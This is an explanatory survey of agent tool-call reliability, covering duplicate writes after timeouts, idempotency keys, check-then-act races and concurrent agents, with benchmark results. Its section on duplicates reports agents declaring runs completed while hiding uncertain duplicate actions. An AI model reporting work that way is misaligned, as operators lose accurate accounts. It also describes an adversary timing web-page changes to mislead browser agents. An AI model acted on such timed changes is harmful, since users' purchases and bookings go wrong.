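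A typical task is to announce a software release on two platforms, open a ticket and email a summary. Every task ends with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. The benchmark makes one chosen write fail in one of twelve ways. Eight of these correspond to the table above. They include two kinds of late request, one that takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sends it and one with a random delay between 40 seconds and two hours. In the other four, such as a rate limit or a renamed field, the error makes clear that the service did nothing. The agent can wait on a simulated clock. It can also refer the problem to a simulated human operator, who sees what happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes.

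Ordinary code grades each run from a ledger of every effect that took place, including those the agent later reversed. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge (an example of compensation), the run still counts as a duplicate, even though the customer's final balance is correct.

Li graded 25,930 runs with nine models from five providers. Most runs used a minimal tool-call loop. Others used one of three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes or Codex CLI), which are ready-made programs that run such a loop.

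### Why checking is not enough

Li proves that an agent cannot always recover from a timeout by checking for the write and retrying only if it finds no trace of it. Suppose each write creates something new, the service accepts no idempotency key, and the request times out. The request may be lost for good, or it may still be in flight and take effect after a delay. Suppose also that the agent bases its decisions only on what it observes, and that it always finishes the task within some time T if the request is lost.

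1. If the request is lost, the agent can finish the task only by resending it, so it resends within T of the timeout.
2. If the request is in flight, the agent sees the same timeout, and its reads return the same results until the late write becomes visible.
3. If the delay is longer than T plus any lag in the reads, nothing the agent has seen by the time it resends differs between the two cases. It therefore resends in the second case too.
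4. The original request then takes effect as well, which makes two.

Suppose an agent posts a release announcement on LinkedIn, the tool times out after 30 seconds, and the original request takes effect at 90 seconds. The last column assumes that the service accepts keys.

| Clock | Agent's side | Posts if the request was lost | Posts if it is in flight | Posts if in flight, same key on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
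| 0:00 | Sends the post | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0:30 | Receives a timeout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0:35 | Lists the posts and finds none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0:40 | Sends the post again, receives "success" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1:30 | (has moved on) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A LIMBO run with Claude Opus 5.5 matched the fourth column. The agent listed the posts before and after resending, then opened the ticket, sent the email and reported the task as completed. The original post appeared at 90 seconds.

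An agent can avoid the proof's conclusion in three ways. It can choose not to resend some lost requests, which gives up the guarantee of finishing. It can ask someone who can see the service's queue, which the reads don't show. Or it can wait, if the service has a stated limit on how long a request can stay in flight. After that time plus the read lag, an empty result means the request is lost. None of LIMBO's tools has such a stated limit, and according to Li, few real services do.

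### Why the same key is enough

Suppose instead that the service accepts an idempotency key with every write and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent resends its request with the same key until it receives a confirmation. The delayed original, the agent's retries and any extra copies made by the network all carry that key, so at most one takes effect, and the confirmation shows that one did. The action therefore happens exactly once, and the agent never has to find out what happened to its first request.

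The first half of the argument depends on how the service handles keys. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) describes a service that looks up a key when a request arrives but doesn't reserve it. The original request passes the lookup and stalls. Because nothing has used the key yet, the second attempt also passes and takes effect. The original then takes effect without another check. This is the same race as Ana and Ben's, with a key instead of a table. The service can prevent it by storing the key under a uniqueness constraint in the same transaction as the write.

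The second half depends on somebody resending the action. The fault-injection study *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) kept the protection against duplicates but switched off the step that reconciles records after a crash. The protection still suppressed duplicates but did not determine which interrupted actions had gone through.

Keys also expire. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises agent developers to delete old keys so that the store doesn't grow without limit, but the guarantee against duplicates ends when the key is deleted. Finally, the agent must send the same key when it retries. In *FinalityBench* (2026), a benchmark on delayed payments, procedures that reused the original payment reference never charged twice, while those that created a new one charged twice whenever the original payment eventually went through.

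### Duplicates by model and fault

Li classes six of the nine models as frontier models. These six duplicated the write in only 0.5% of runs when the answer was lost, because they nearly always checked before resending, and in 8% when a server error hid a successful write. The rate was much higher when the request was in flight for 90 seconds (56%) or the network delivered it twice (74%).

| Model | Lost answer, misleading error or partial batch | Request in flight | Delivered twice |
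|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

The first six rows are the frontier models. GPT-4.1 completed only 87% of its planned runs, so the pooled figures leave it out.

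The figures in the last column are nearly identical because of the benchmark's design. Double delivery produces no error for an agent to react to, so the outcome depends on whether the write had a key or was harmless to repeat. About three quarters of the writes that LIMBO targets had no key and were harmful to repeat. A company whose services accepted more keys would see a lower rate with the same models.

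For requests in flight, the models do differ, but the estimates of how much are imprecise. The 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra, for example, runs from 13% to 42%. Not resending the write protected agents, and about 99% of the 84 runs in which the agent never resent it ended correctly.

All 123 runs in which the agent waited at least a minute before resending produced a duplicate. In nearly all of them, the agent waited for the read lag given in the tool's description but counted it from the timeout, although the lag starts when the request takes effect. Suppose an email request takes effect at 1:30 and the email appears in the Sent folder two minutes later, at 3:30. An agent that receives a timeout at 0:30 and waits the documented two minutes checks the folder at 2:30, finds nothing and sends the email again.

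Frontier models duplicated fewer writes when they could not read them back (13%) than when reads were up to date (28%) or lagged (31%). Without reads, they referred the problem to the operator in 87% of runs. The test conditions favor referral because the simulated operator always answers truthfully and the 15-minute wait is long enough for a 90-second request to complete, whereas a real support desk may lack both the access and the time.

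### Giving every write a key

Li then changed the tools so that every write that could cause a duplicate accepted a key, and mentioned the key in the tool's description. With no other change, four models (three frontier models and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash) attached keys in 98% of runs, and their duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for requests in flight and from 74% to 7% for double delivery.

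The remaining duplicates came from missing or invented keys. Agents retried a late request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these ended in a duplicate. In two cases the agent invented a new key for the second attempt, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both ended in a duplicate. A harness could prevent invented keys by creating one key for each intended action and using it in place of any key the model supplies.

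The choice of harness made little difference. Without the extra keys, the duplicate rate was between 26% and 30% in all three production harnesses and the minimal loop. With keys everywhere, GPT-5.6 Sol produced no duplicates in any of them.

### What waiting achieves and costs

To test waiting properly, Li had the software around the model hold back each repeated write until a set time after the original, then check whether the original had taken effect. For requests in flight, the table shows the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once.

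| Method | 90-second delay | Random delay, 40 s to 2 h | Average simulated time, random delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforced wait | 39% | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | not tested | – |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 min |

When every late request lands at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes works better than keys as the agents used them, and adds about a minute to the run. Waiting is a good remedy when a service guarantees a short limit on delays. With random delays, an hour's wait still failed in 16% of runs, mostly because the request landed after the hour. Few customers would stay in a chat for 50 minutes to learn whether a booking had worked. The exact percentages depend on the spread of delays Li chose, but any fixed wait fails for requests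 that take longer than the wait.

### Retries that the model never sees

Many software libraries automatically resend a failed request before reporting the failure to the program that called them. When Li added a layer that did this, with up to three retries and increasingly long pauses between them, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. After a lost response, a frontier model would usually have checked whether the action had gone through, but the duplicate already existed by the time the model received any response.

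*UndoBench* (2026) found the same with a simple retry rule. In five workflows whose tools had neither keys nor database constraints, resending after a lost answer duplicated the action in all 400 trials. In a sixth workflow, a uniqueness constraint in the database rejected the second attempt every time.

Agent frameworks can also cause duplicate actions. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, surveyed 12 frameworks and found that users or developers had reported problems with side effects in every one, including duplicate emails and repeated charges. None enforced exactly-once action at the point where the agent calls a tool. Some frameworks restore the agent's saved state after a crash. The model then writes its request again, often with a new reference number, and the service accepts it as a new transaction. The application therefore has a strong reason to create the key and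 store it outside the model. The survey collected complaints, so it cannot show how often users encounter these problems.

### Wrappers that check before resending

A wrapper is code placed around a tool that handles failures before they reach the model. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) built a wrapper that reads the database after an ambiguous failure and classifies the write as completed, missing or still uncertain. It resends the write only if it is missing. The check has to cover the whole result, because a half-finished record would pass a test for the row's existence alone. For an invoice, the wrapper compares the number and the amount.

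The researchers tested the wrapper on two tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice, using only Gemini Flash-Lite. They did 300 runs with simulated faults at three levels. At the highest level, the wrapper cut duplicates from 72% to 20% for account activation and from 76% to 20% for invoice recording. Each rate comes from only 25 runs. The comparison also favours the wrapper, because the researchers prompted the unwrapped agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys.

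In a further test, a version of the wrapper that checked but never resent produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for blind retries. The difference between 20% and 28% may be due to chance, although each retry gives the tool another opportunity to fail.

Li rebuilt this kind of wrapper for LIMBO and found much smaller effects. The wrapper raised exactly-once success from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and made no real difference to the three frontier models, which already checked without it. A fuller version, which also added keys where tools accepted them and blocked repeats it could not verify, raised MAI-Code-1.1-Flash's rate to 76%.

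The fuller version of the wrapper made GPT-6 Sol worse at handling requests in flight. In this version, the model was told that the wrapper would verify before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then referred fewer of these cases to the operator (3% of runs, down from 12%) and more often checked and resent the request. Its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The wrapper's check was no better than the model's own at detecting the queued request.

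No wrapper on the agent's side could have solved everything. An ideal one, given advance information about whether each delayed request would take effect, reached 87% on the original tools. Most of its failures were writes without keys that were delivered twice.

For services that don't accept a key, lecture slides from UT Austin recommend putting a unique marker in the effect itself, such as a line in the description of a proposed code change, and searching for it before retrying. The marker removes any doubt that a record found this way is the right one. But the search can't find a marker for a request that is still in flight, so the proof about checking applies here too. The slides also explain why a private log can't replace the marker. A program that logs the action and crashes before acting will later skip an action that never happened, while one that acts and crashes before logging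 will later repeat the action.

### Two earlier studies

Two other 2026 projects reached similar conclusions from narrower evidence. According to Li, Sun's *Did It Happen?* tested five models on pairs of cases with identical timeouts, where the write had taken effect in only one case of each pair. The models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. Sun did not cover delayed reads or partly executed writes. LIMBO uses the same pairing and adds late requests and double delivery.

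Gopnal Swamy's IdempotencyBench used scripted agents instead of language models. It attributed exactly-once behaviour to the system beneath the agent rather than to the agent's prompt. It also found that idempotency keys prevent duplicate actions only if they stay the same across retries. Li's 58 runs with missing or altered keys confirm this for language models.

### How a key's description changes its use

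An agent may see several keys, for instance in a log that also contains other requests. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models pick the right key. Each test was a single decision after a timeout and an inconclusive check, on one of four software tasks such as creating an issue or a release. The prompt included the original key and a statement that only this key would protect a second attempt. Most tests also included an invalid extra key, and the researchers varied only its description.

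A retry counts as justified if the chosen key protects against a duplicate, or if the evidence shows that the original action has not taken effect and no longer can. If the original happened to be lost, an unjustified retry would leave no duplicate in LIMBO's ledger, but RetryBench still marks the decision as unsupported.

With 40 decisions per description, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's models, chose as follows:

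| Description of the extra key | Reused the valid key | Retried with the invalid key | Left the matter open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key shown | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

Luna reused the valid key 27 of 120 times with three further phrasings of the first kind, and 113 of 120 times with three of the second. Its sibling models, Sol and Terra, reused the valid key every time. All three models ran with reasoning switched off, and the test used only four tasks, so the results can't show how often a deployed agent would pick the wrong key.

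An agent that leaves a write's outcome unresolved avoids a duplicate but may leave the task undone. In another RetryBench test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions, although in LIMBO it duplicated 65% of the writes still in flight. Liu and colleagues note that the tasks and settings differ, and that an agent can leave the outcome unresolved at one decision and then resend the write later in a longer run.

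### Duplicates reported as completed

In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate. Agents reported 90% of these runs as completed, and in 80% they also listed no action as uncertain, although the reporting tool asked for a list of uncertain actions. An operator who read only these reports would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

The reports that followed a double delivery were reasonable, because the tool had returned a plain success. Those that followed a timeout were less reasonable, because the agent had sent the write twice and could have reported that. The application could also keep a list of writes with unknown outcomes and check them an hour later, when most late requests will have reached the database. This wouldn't prevent a duplicate, but it would leave time to refund a customer before the bill arrives.

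### From injected faults to real ones

LIMBO's rates apply to runs in which the benchmark caused a fault, and none of these studies measures how often such faults occur in real services. Suppose an airline's agent makes 10,000 writes a day and 10 of them time out, nine because the answer was lost and one because the request is still in flight. At the frontier models' rates, the lost answers would lead to a duplicate about every three weeks, and the in-flight requests would lead to one about every two days. The rarer fault would therefore cause most of the duplicates. A different mix of faults would change this result, and only the airline's own logs could show how often each fault occurs.

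Most customers who request a refund don't ask for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed the sentence asking for this from the instructions, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for requests in flight.

Other tests suggest the 0.5% rate after a lost answer may be too low for ordinary use. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, a 2026 benchmark, counted runs in which an agent resent a write that had already taken effect or failed to resend one that had not. One of these happened in 11.8% of runs with faults for Claude Fable 5.1, 27.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 77.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. Roughly a third of these were true duplicates, and in the rest the second attempt changed nothing.

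*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied failures that occurred without being injected, using recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Agents in AppWorld write short programs that make several changes at once. When a program fails partway, the agent rewrites it and continues. A check of the database confirmed that 145 of 200 suspected cases, from ten models, had stopped partway, and 30 recoveries did harm.

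Keys can also be computed from a request's contents, so that two identical requests share one. In 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, such a key would have matched every harmful write. But in 30 runs it would also have matched writes that the task required, as when a customer wants two identical gift cards. A key therefore has to identify the intended action, which can't always be determined from the request's contents.

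In two thirds of the harmful recoveries, the agent duplicated an action. In the others, it deleted the user's data or made a wrong change for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product, which an idempotency key would not have blocked.

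## TOCTOU-Bench and OutfitterBench: bookings made on an outdated or incomplete check

An idempotency key makes a booking take effect only once, but it doesn't show whether the booking is still right. An agent may check that a table is free, wait for the customer to agree, and book it after somebody else has taken it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, in which a program acts on a fact that has changed since the program checked it. Lilienthal and Hong built TOCTOU-Bench to study the problem in agents that call tools.

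A check can also be incomplete from the start. *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a simulated rental shop. Some agents promised the same equipment to two customers, although both bookings were in the shop's records and nobody had changed either one.

### How thinking time widens the gap

Jiang and colleagues put a single reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds for agents that operate web pages. Suppose other customers change a record at random, once an hour on average. An ordinary booking program can check the record and make the booking within 10 milliseconds, and the chance that a change falls in that gap is about 1 in 360,000. The chance rises to about 1 in 360 for a gap of 10 seconds, and to about 1 in 16 if the agent waits four minutes for a customer to answer. Such changes would be more frequent if several agents wrote to the same records, which is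 the situation CoAgent addresses.

Tests often hide this delay. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, a paper on simulated rescue tasks, Zheng (2025) points out that many simulated environments stay frozen while the model computes, which makes slow planners look better than they are. The paper instead converts thinking time into simulator frames and advances the world by that many before the agent acts. At 30 frames per second, a four-second decision takes 120 frames. τ-bench does not advance its environment to account for thinking time.

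In Jiang and colleagues' threat model, the adversary controls a web page that the agent visits and can make the page change on a timer. Planning took 10 to 15 seconds in their tests, so a change within ten seconds of the agent reading the page would always come before it acted. The page can still work normally for human visitors. To do the same in a shared database, the adversary would need an ordinary right to change the record, such as a seller's right to change a price.

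### Which plans count as vulnerable

TOCTOU-Bench takes its tasks from AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. Lilienthal and Hong removed the tasks designed for prompt injection and those that needed only one tool call, which left 66. They examined the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand. They counted a task as vulnerable if one call reads the state of a resource, a later call depends on that state, and the state could change in between. Of the 66 tasks, 56 are vulnerable.

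In one task, the agent has to find the Slack channel where Alice asked about her coffee mug and reply that the mug is in the meeting room. Someone could delete or answer her question after the agent reads it but before the agent replies.

The label therefore marks an opportunity for error, and the possible harm ranges from a redundant message to a payment that should not have gone out. No other party changed a record in any of the reported measurements. The rule also applies to almost any agent that reads before it writes, although reading first is usually good practice. A count of vulnerable plans reflects how often tasks require a read followed by a write more than how often agents cause damage.

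### Rewriting, monitoring and fusing

Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences, using GPT-4o as the agent's main model.

The first rewrites the user's request before the agent sees it. "Check if file X exists. If it does, open it" becomes an instruction to open the file only if it exists at the time of access. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 and made no safe plan vulnerable. The researchers attribute the small effect to the requests, which were so explicit that the agent had little choice of tools. The tools probably mattered too, because an agent that has only separate tools for checking and acting can't do both in one step.

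The second defence, State Integrity Monitoring, monitors the order of tool calls rather than the records, despite its name. GPT-4o first reads all the tool descriptions and labels each ordered pair of tools that could form a risky check and use. During a run, ordinary code compares the agent's calls with this list and can stop the second call in a listed pair and alert the user. The monitor caught 25% of vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the sequences the agent planned. It uses only the tool descriptions, while the people labelling the tasks also considered the request and the plan.

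The third defence replaces a risky pair of calls with one fused tool that runs both, with no model step in between. In the Slack environment, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

A shorter gap between the check and the write helps only if the tool uses what it has just read. In the log of the coffee-mug task, the agent listed the channels, read the messages in four of them, chose one and wrote its reply. The monitor then matched the channel listing with the reply and substituted a fused tool that lists the channels again before sending. The log doesn't show the fused tool comparing the new list with the old one, or looking again for Alice's question. In another logged task, the agent had already composed a web page from employees' messages when the fused tool fetched a page again and posted the text. For a booking, the fused tool's code would have to check the table's status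 and refuse to book it if somebody had taken it.

### What fell from 12% to 8%

With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five across the 66 tasks. These rates are hard to reconcile with the hand labels, under which 55 of the 66 original plans (83%) were vulnerable.

The monitor's results suggest an explanation. On the agent's own sequences, its AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57. For a detector that gives only a yes or a no,

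AUC = (1 + share of vulnerable sequences caught − share of safe sequences flagged) / 2

With 14% caught, a score of 0.57 means the monitor flagged almost no safe sequences. It would then have flagged about eight of 55 runs, which is 12% of the 66. The 12% is therefore probably the share of runs in which the monitor detected a vulnerability, and most vulnerable runs would have gone uncounted. If so, the fall to 8% means about three fewer detections. The paper doesn't say whether those three runs became safe or the monitor missed them after the rewriting.

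### When the page changes before the click

Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* and found only two devoted to this kind of race, TOCTOU-Bench and a study of browser agents by Jiang and colleagues. Rashidi attributes these races to a broader design fault, software that checks something once and trusts it from then on. Another example of this fault is a permission that stays valid after the task that needed it has ended.

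Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases, nine on pages built for the study and five on real websites. In five cases the layout changed, for example when a subscription box appeared where the agent was about to click. In seven cases a value changed. In one, the agent was to buy a ticket only if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. Another case used a shared Google Sheets document, where the agent's entry could conflict with another user's edit. In the last two cases, a login code or a CAPTCHA expired before the agent could submit it.

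The agents failed in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case. Seven agents failed every case. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, handled all five layout changes but failed the other nine cases. They select a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen, which helps when the layout changes but not when the price beside the button does. The researchers used their own pages and made the changes while the agents were planning, so these results don't show how often ordinary websites cause such errors.

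Their mitigation checks for page changes before each click. While the agent plans, two monitoring functions built into the browser record changes to the page's elements, text and layout. If the record shows a relevant change just before the click, the mitigation cancels the click and alerts the user. In tests on one of the agents that had failed every case, with ten runs per case, it reduced the share of failed cases from 100% to 0%. It added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. A warning in the prompt to watch for page updates made no measurable difference.

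The evaluation counted wrongful actions but not completed tasks, so a gate that cancelled every click would have scored just as well. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other harmless updates can trigger needless alerts. The gate also can't detect changes that don't appear on the page. If the last seat sells but the airline's server doesn't update the page, the gate allows the click.

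The gap between the final check and the click lasts about 0.13 seconds. If planning time varies evenly between a and b seconds and the gap lasts w seconds, an adversary who picks the best moment succeeds with probability w / (b − a), which is 2.6% for planning times of 10 to 15 seconds. In real attempts, the change landed in the gap 2 times in 1,000 with a fixed time and 3 times in 1,000 with a random time. This formula therefore overestimated the risk about tenfold, which is unsurprising because actual planning times don't vary so evenly. An adversary could still succeed a few times on a page that thousands of agents visit.

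### Putting the condition inside the write

A database can completely close the gap between check and write by testing the condition as part of the write. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters using 16 infrastructure operations on PostgreSQL, such as restarting a job or granting a user a role. In many of the trials, another program changed the database between the agent's read and its write. Some of these changes made the planned write unsafe, while others, such as an update to an audit field, did not.

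One method reread the record, checked it in the application's code and then wrote unconditionally. When the other program changed the record between that check and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same rate as with no check. The experiment forced every change into that gap, so the rate in a real service would be much lower, but a fused tool that reads and then writes without a condition or a lock has the same weakness.

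Three conditions inside the write prevented all the unsafe writes in these trials but differed in how many safe ones they blocked:

| Condition for the write to succeed | Safe writes blocked after a harmless change |
|---|---|
| Nothing anywhere in the database has changed | 100% |
| This record's version number has not changed | 80% |
| The facts that make the write safe still hold | 0% |

If a waiter adds a note that table 12 wobbles, the version number of that table's database row goes up. A version check would then reject a booking by an agent that read the row before the note was added, while a check that the table is free would accept it.

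The version check let no unsafe writes through when the application stored the version number itself. When the language model had to repeat the number it had seen, unsafe writes got through on 4.9% of decisions across three small models. One of them, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes a change to the record had raised its version to exactly that wrong number, so the check passed.

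Testing the facts directly works only if the developer lists all the relevant ones. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that the declared conditions didn't cover, and all five got past the check. When they removed the policy condition in a simulator, 8.3% of decisions led to an unsafe write for most of the models, compared with none when the conditions were complete.

### A rental shop with one manager

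OutfitterBench removes the outside party almost entirely. For 200 simulated days, the agent manages a shop in Beijing that rents out tents, sleeping bags and other outdoor equipment. It starts with 27 items, can buy from a catalogue of 46 products, and receives about 1,100 reservation requests. It also sets prices and limits how much equipment walk-in customers may take. It tries to finish with the highest combined value of cash and equipment, minus debts. Each day begins a new model session, so the agent must rely on the shop's records, its saved notes and a handover message from the day before.

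The customers follow programmed rules. They can send requests and accept or refuse offers, but they can't edit the booking calendar. The tool that confirms a booking doesn't check whether the shop will have the equipment. The agent's instructions state this, and also that returned equipment needs cleaning and can't go out again the same day.

Huang and colleagues tested seven models, with one run in each of two simulated worlds. To see how well the agents planned, they examined the calendar at the end of each day on which an agent had confirmed a booking. A new booking counts as covered if

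promised(i, d) ≤ stock(i, d) for every product i in it and every date d with p ≤ d < r + g

Here p is the pickup date, r is the return date and g is the number of days set aside for turnaround. Promised(i, d) is the total quantity of product i that all bookings, including the new one, require on date d. Stock includes equipment the shop has ordered, and the calculation leaves out walk-ins, damage and late returns.

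Averaged over the two worlds, the share of new bookings that were covered was:

| Agent's model | No turnaround | One day | Two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 97% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 95% | 82% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 95% | 88% | 68% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 84% | 64% |
| GLM 5.2 | 92% | 78% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91% | 74% | 60% |

The first column assumes that equipment can go out again on the day it returns. Even then, between 1% and 9% of bookings were short because the agent had promised more than the shop owned. The middle column applies the shop's actual rule, which includes a cleaning day, so the drop from the first column shows how often a booking depended on skipping that day. The drop is small for the top three models but 16 points for DeepSeek. The last column shows how much slack remained by adding one more day before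 each item can be used again. With that extra day, about a quarter of Opus's bookings would be short, although it had followed the actual rule almost every time.

The exact order of the models is uncertain because there were only two worlds, but the top three were ahead of the other four in both when one turnaround day was required. None of the agents had a command line or a general programming tool. An agent that could write a short script to add up its commitments might have done better.

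### One lantern and two customers

GPT-6.1 Sol, the best performer, still double-booked the shop's only long-running lantern. On day 78 it accepted a booking for days 90 to 92. On day 82 it received a request for days 89 to 92, looked up the earlier booking, and accepted the new one as feasible. It noticed the conflict on day 88. The first customer would not change the booking, and the second collected the lantern on day 89. The shop cancelled the first customer's booking and paid 40.50 yuan in compensation.

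The lookup on day 82 was current, and nothing changed before Sol confirmed. Rereading the record just before confirming would have given Sol the same correct information, from which it had already drawn the wrong conclusion.

DeepSeek had applied the cleaning rule correctly by day 39 of the run, but it made an error on day 178 with a booking for three chairs. It counted one usable chair, with the others due back on the pickup day. It then saw that the booking was already confirmed and concluded that chairs could go out again on the day they returned. Its only basis for this was its own earlier confirmation, which was not evidence that the chairs would be ready. It wrote the false rule in its notes for the next day. The chairs came back on time but were still being cleaned at pickup, so the shop had to cancel the booking.

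In a third case, the conflicting rental came from the shop's own automatic counter, whereas in other settings it would come from a rival customer. Sol accepted a booking for a tent from day 83 but didn't limit walk-in rentals to keep the tent available. The counter rented it to a walk-in customer on day 81, and it came back on day 84, a day too late.

Across the two worlds, 2–5% of the relevant confirmations by Sol, Opus and Luna left an earlier booking short, compared with 14–20% for the other four models.

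### What "book only if still free" would cure

The confirmation tool could use a single operation that checks whether equipment is still free and books it only if it is. Which errors this would prevent depends on how the code defines "free".

| Case | Cause | Would the operation prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Table 12 at the restaurant | Ben booked it while Ana was deciding | Yes |
| Ticket with a $600 limit | The price rose before the click | Only if the purchase carries the limit and the seller's system enforces it |
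| Sol's lantern | The agent overlooked an overlap with its own booking | Yes, if the code checks every day of the rental |
| DeepSeek's chairs | The agent left out the cleaning day | Yes, if the code adds it |
| Sol's tent | A walk-in rental took promised equipment | Only if walk-in rentals use the same test |
| Any item returned late | The forecast was wrong | No |

The lantern was free on day 89, when the second customer wanted to collect it, because the first booking began on day 90. A tool that checked only the pickup date would have wrongly accepted both bookings. A uniqueness constraint on the item and start date would also have accepted them, because the start dates differ.

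If a check is only outdated, running the same test as part of the write is enough. An incomplete check needs a better test, and the agent can't reliably do the arithmetic for it. The code has to add up every commitment for each day, including cleaning, and every tool that uses equipment has to apply the result, including the tool that sells old stock.

Huang and colleagues didn't give their agents such a tool, but they ran a fixed program called Calendar that follows a similar rule. It accepts a booking only if the projected calendar shows no conflict, allowing one day for turnaround. Calendar delivered 92% of the bookings that the shop could have kept, compared with 73% for GLM and 96% for Sol. It also created more value than four of the seven models in both worlds. Its remaining failures presumably came from late returns, damage and slow cleaning, which a check on the day of booking can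 only estimate.

A strict test would also block some good decisions. DeepSeek once found that two accepted bookings needed the same sleeping bag and pad. It paid 7.86 yuan to cancel the one worth 13.20 and kept the one worth 73.50. If the less valuable booking had come first, a tool that refused all conflicts would have rejected the more valuable one. The refusal could instead include the conflicting booking and the cost of cancelling it, so that the agent could decide whether to cancel it before accepting the second.

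## CoAgent: several agents writing to the same state

OutfitterBench's rental shop had one manager, so its double bookings were that agent's own mistakes. When several agents write to the same records at once, the result can be wrong even if each agent acts correctly, as with Ana's and Ben's bookings for table 12. Two-phase locking and optimistic concurrency control are the standard ways databases prevent this. Both work for agents, but they can take longer than running the agents one after another. CoAgent, a system by Lyu and colleagues, lets the agents run at the same time and notifies an agent when another's write may have disrupted its plan.

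### Table 12 with 40 seconds of thought

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask their agent to book table 12, or table 14 if 12 is taken, so neither agent has to check back with them. Each agent reads the bookings, thinks for 40 seconds and then writes its booking. The thinking uses 2,000 tokens per agent, the units of text that model providers charge for. Ben's agent starts 10 seconds after Ana's. If it instead waited for Ana's to finish, the two bookings would take 80 seconds and 4,000 tokens in total, and Ana would get table 12 and Ben table 14.

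Under two-phase locking, an agent takes a read lock on a record before reading it and a write lock before changing it, and keeps all its locks until it finishes. Several agents can hold read locks on the same record, but an agent can take a write lock only if no other agent holds any lock on that record. Under optimistic control, agents take no locks and keep their changes private. When an agent finishes, the system checks whether anything the agent read has changed. If so, the system discards the agent's work and the agent starts again.

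| Clock | No control | Two-phase locking | Optimistic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Ana's agent reads "free" | Ana's agent takes a read lock, reads "free" | Ana's agent reads "free", version 7 |
| 0:10 | Ben's agent reads "free" | Ben's agent takes a read lock, reads "free" | Ben's agent reads "free", version 7 |
| 0:40 | Ana's agent books table 12 | Ana's agent requests the write lock and waits | Ana's booking passes the check, version 8 |
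| 0:50 | Ben's agent books table 12 | Ben's agent requests it too; the system cancels his agent's work, and Ana's agent books table 12 | Ben's booking fails the check, and his agent starts again |
| 1:30 | – | Ben's agent books table 14 | Ben's agent books table 14 |
| Tokens | 4,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

With no control and no constraint in the database, the agents finish soonest but double-book the table. Locking leads to a deadlock at 0:50, because each agent is waiting for the other to release its read lock. The system has to cancel one agent's work to let the other continue. With either method, Ben's agent does its thinking twice and finishes 10 seconds later than if the agents had taken turns.

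Locking would work better if Ana's agent took the write lock at the start. Ben's agent would then wait from 0:10 to 0:40 and finish at 1:20, with no repeated work. But before reading anything, Ana's agent would have to know which record it was going to change.

### Why agents strain both methods

Database transactions are short, so waiting for a lock or repeating the work takes little time. An agent can hold a lock through minutes of inference, blocking other agents, and a failed check can discard minutes of work.

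Agents also read widely and unpredictably. Lyu and colleagues describe agents that search whole code repositories or list every service in a system before deciding what matters. Each record an agent reads must either be locked or can void the agent's work if it changes, even when the change is harmless. If Ben's agent read the whole evening's bookings, a new note about an allergy at table 3 would make it start again.

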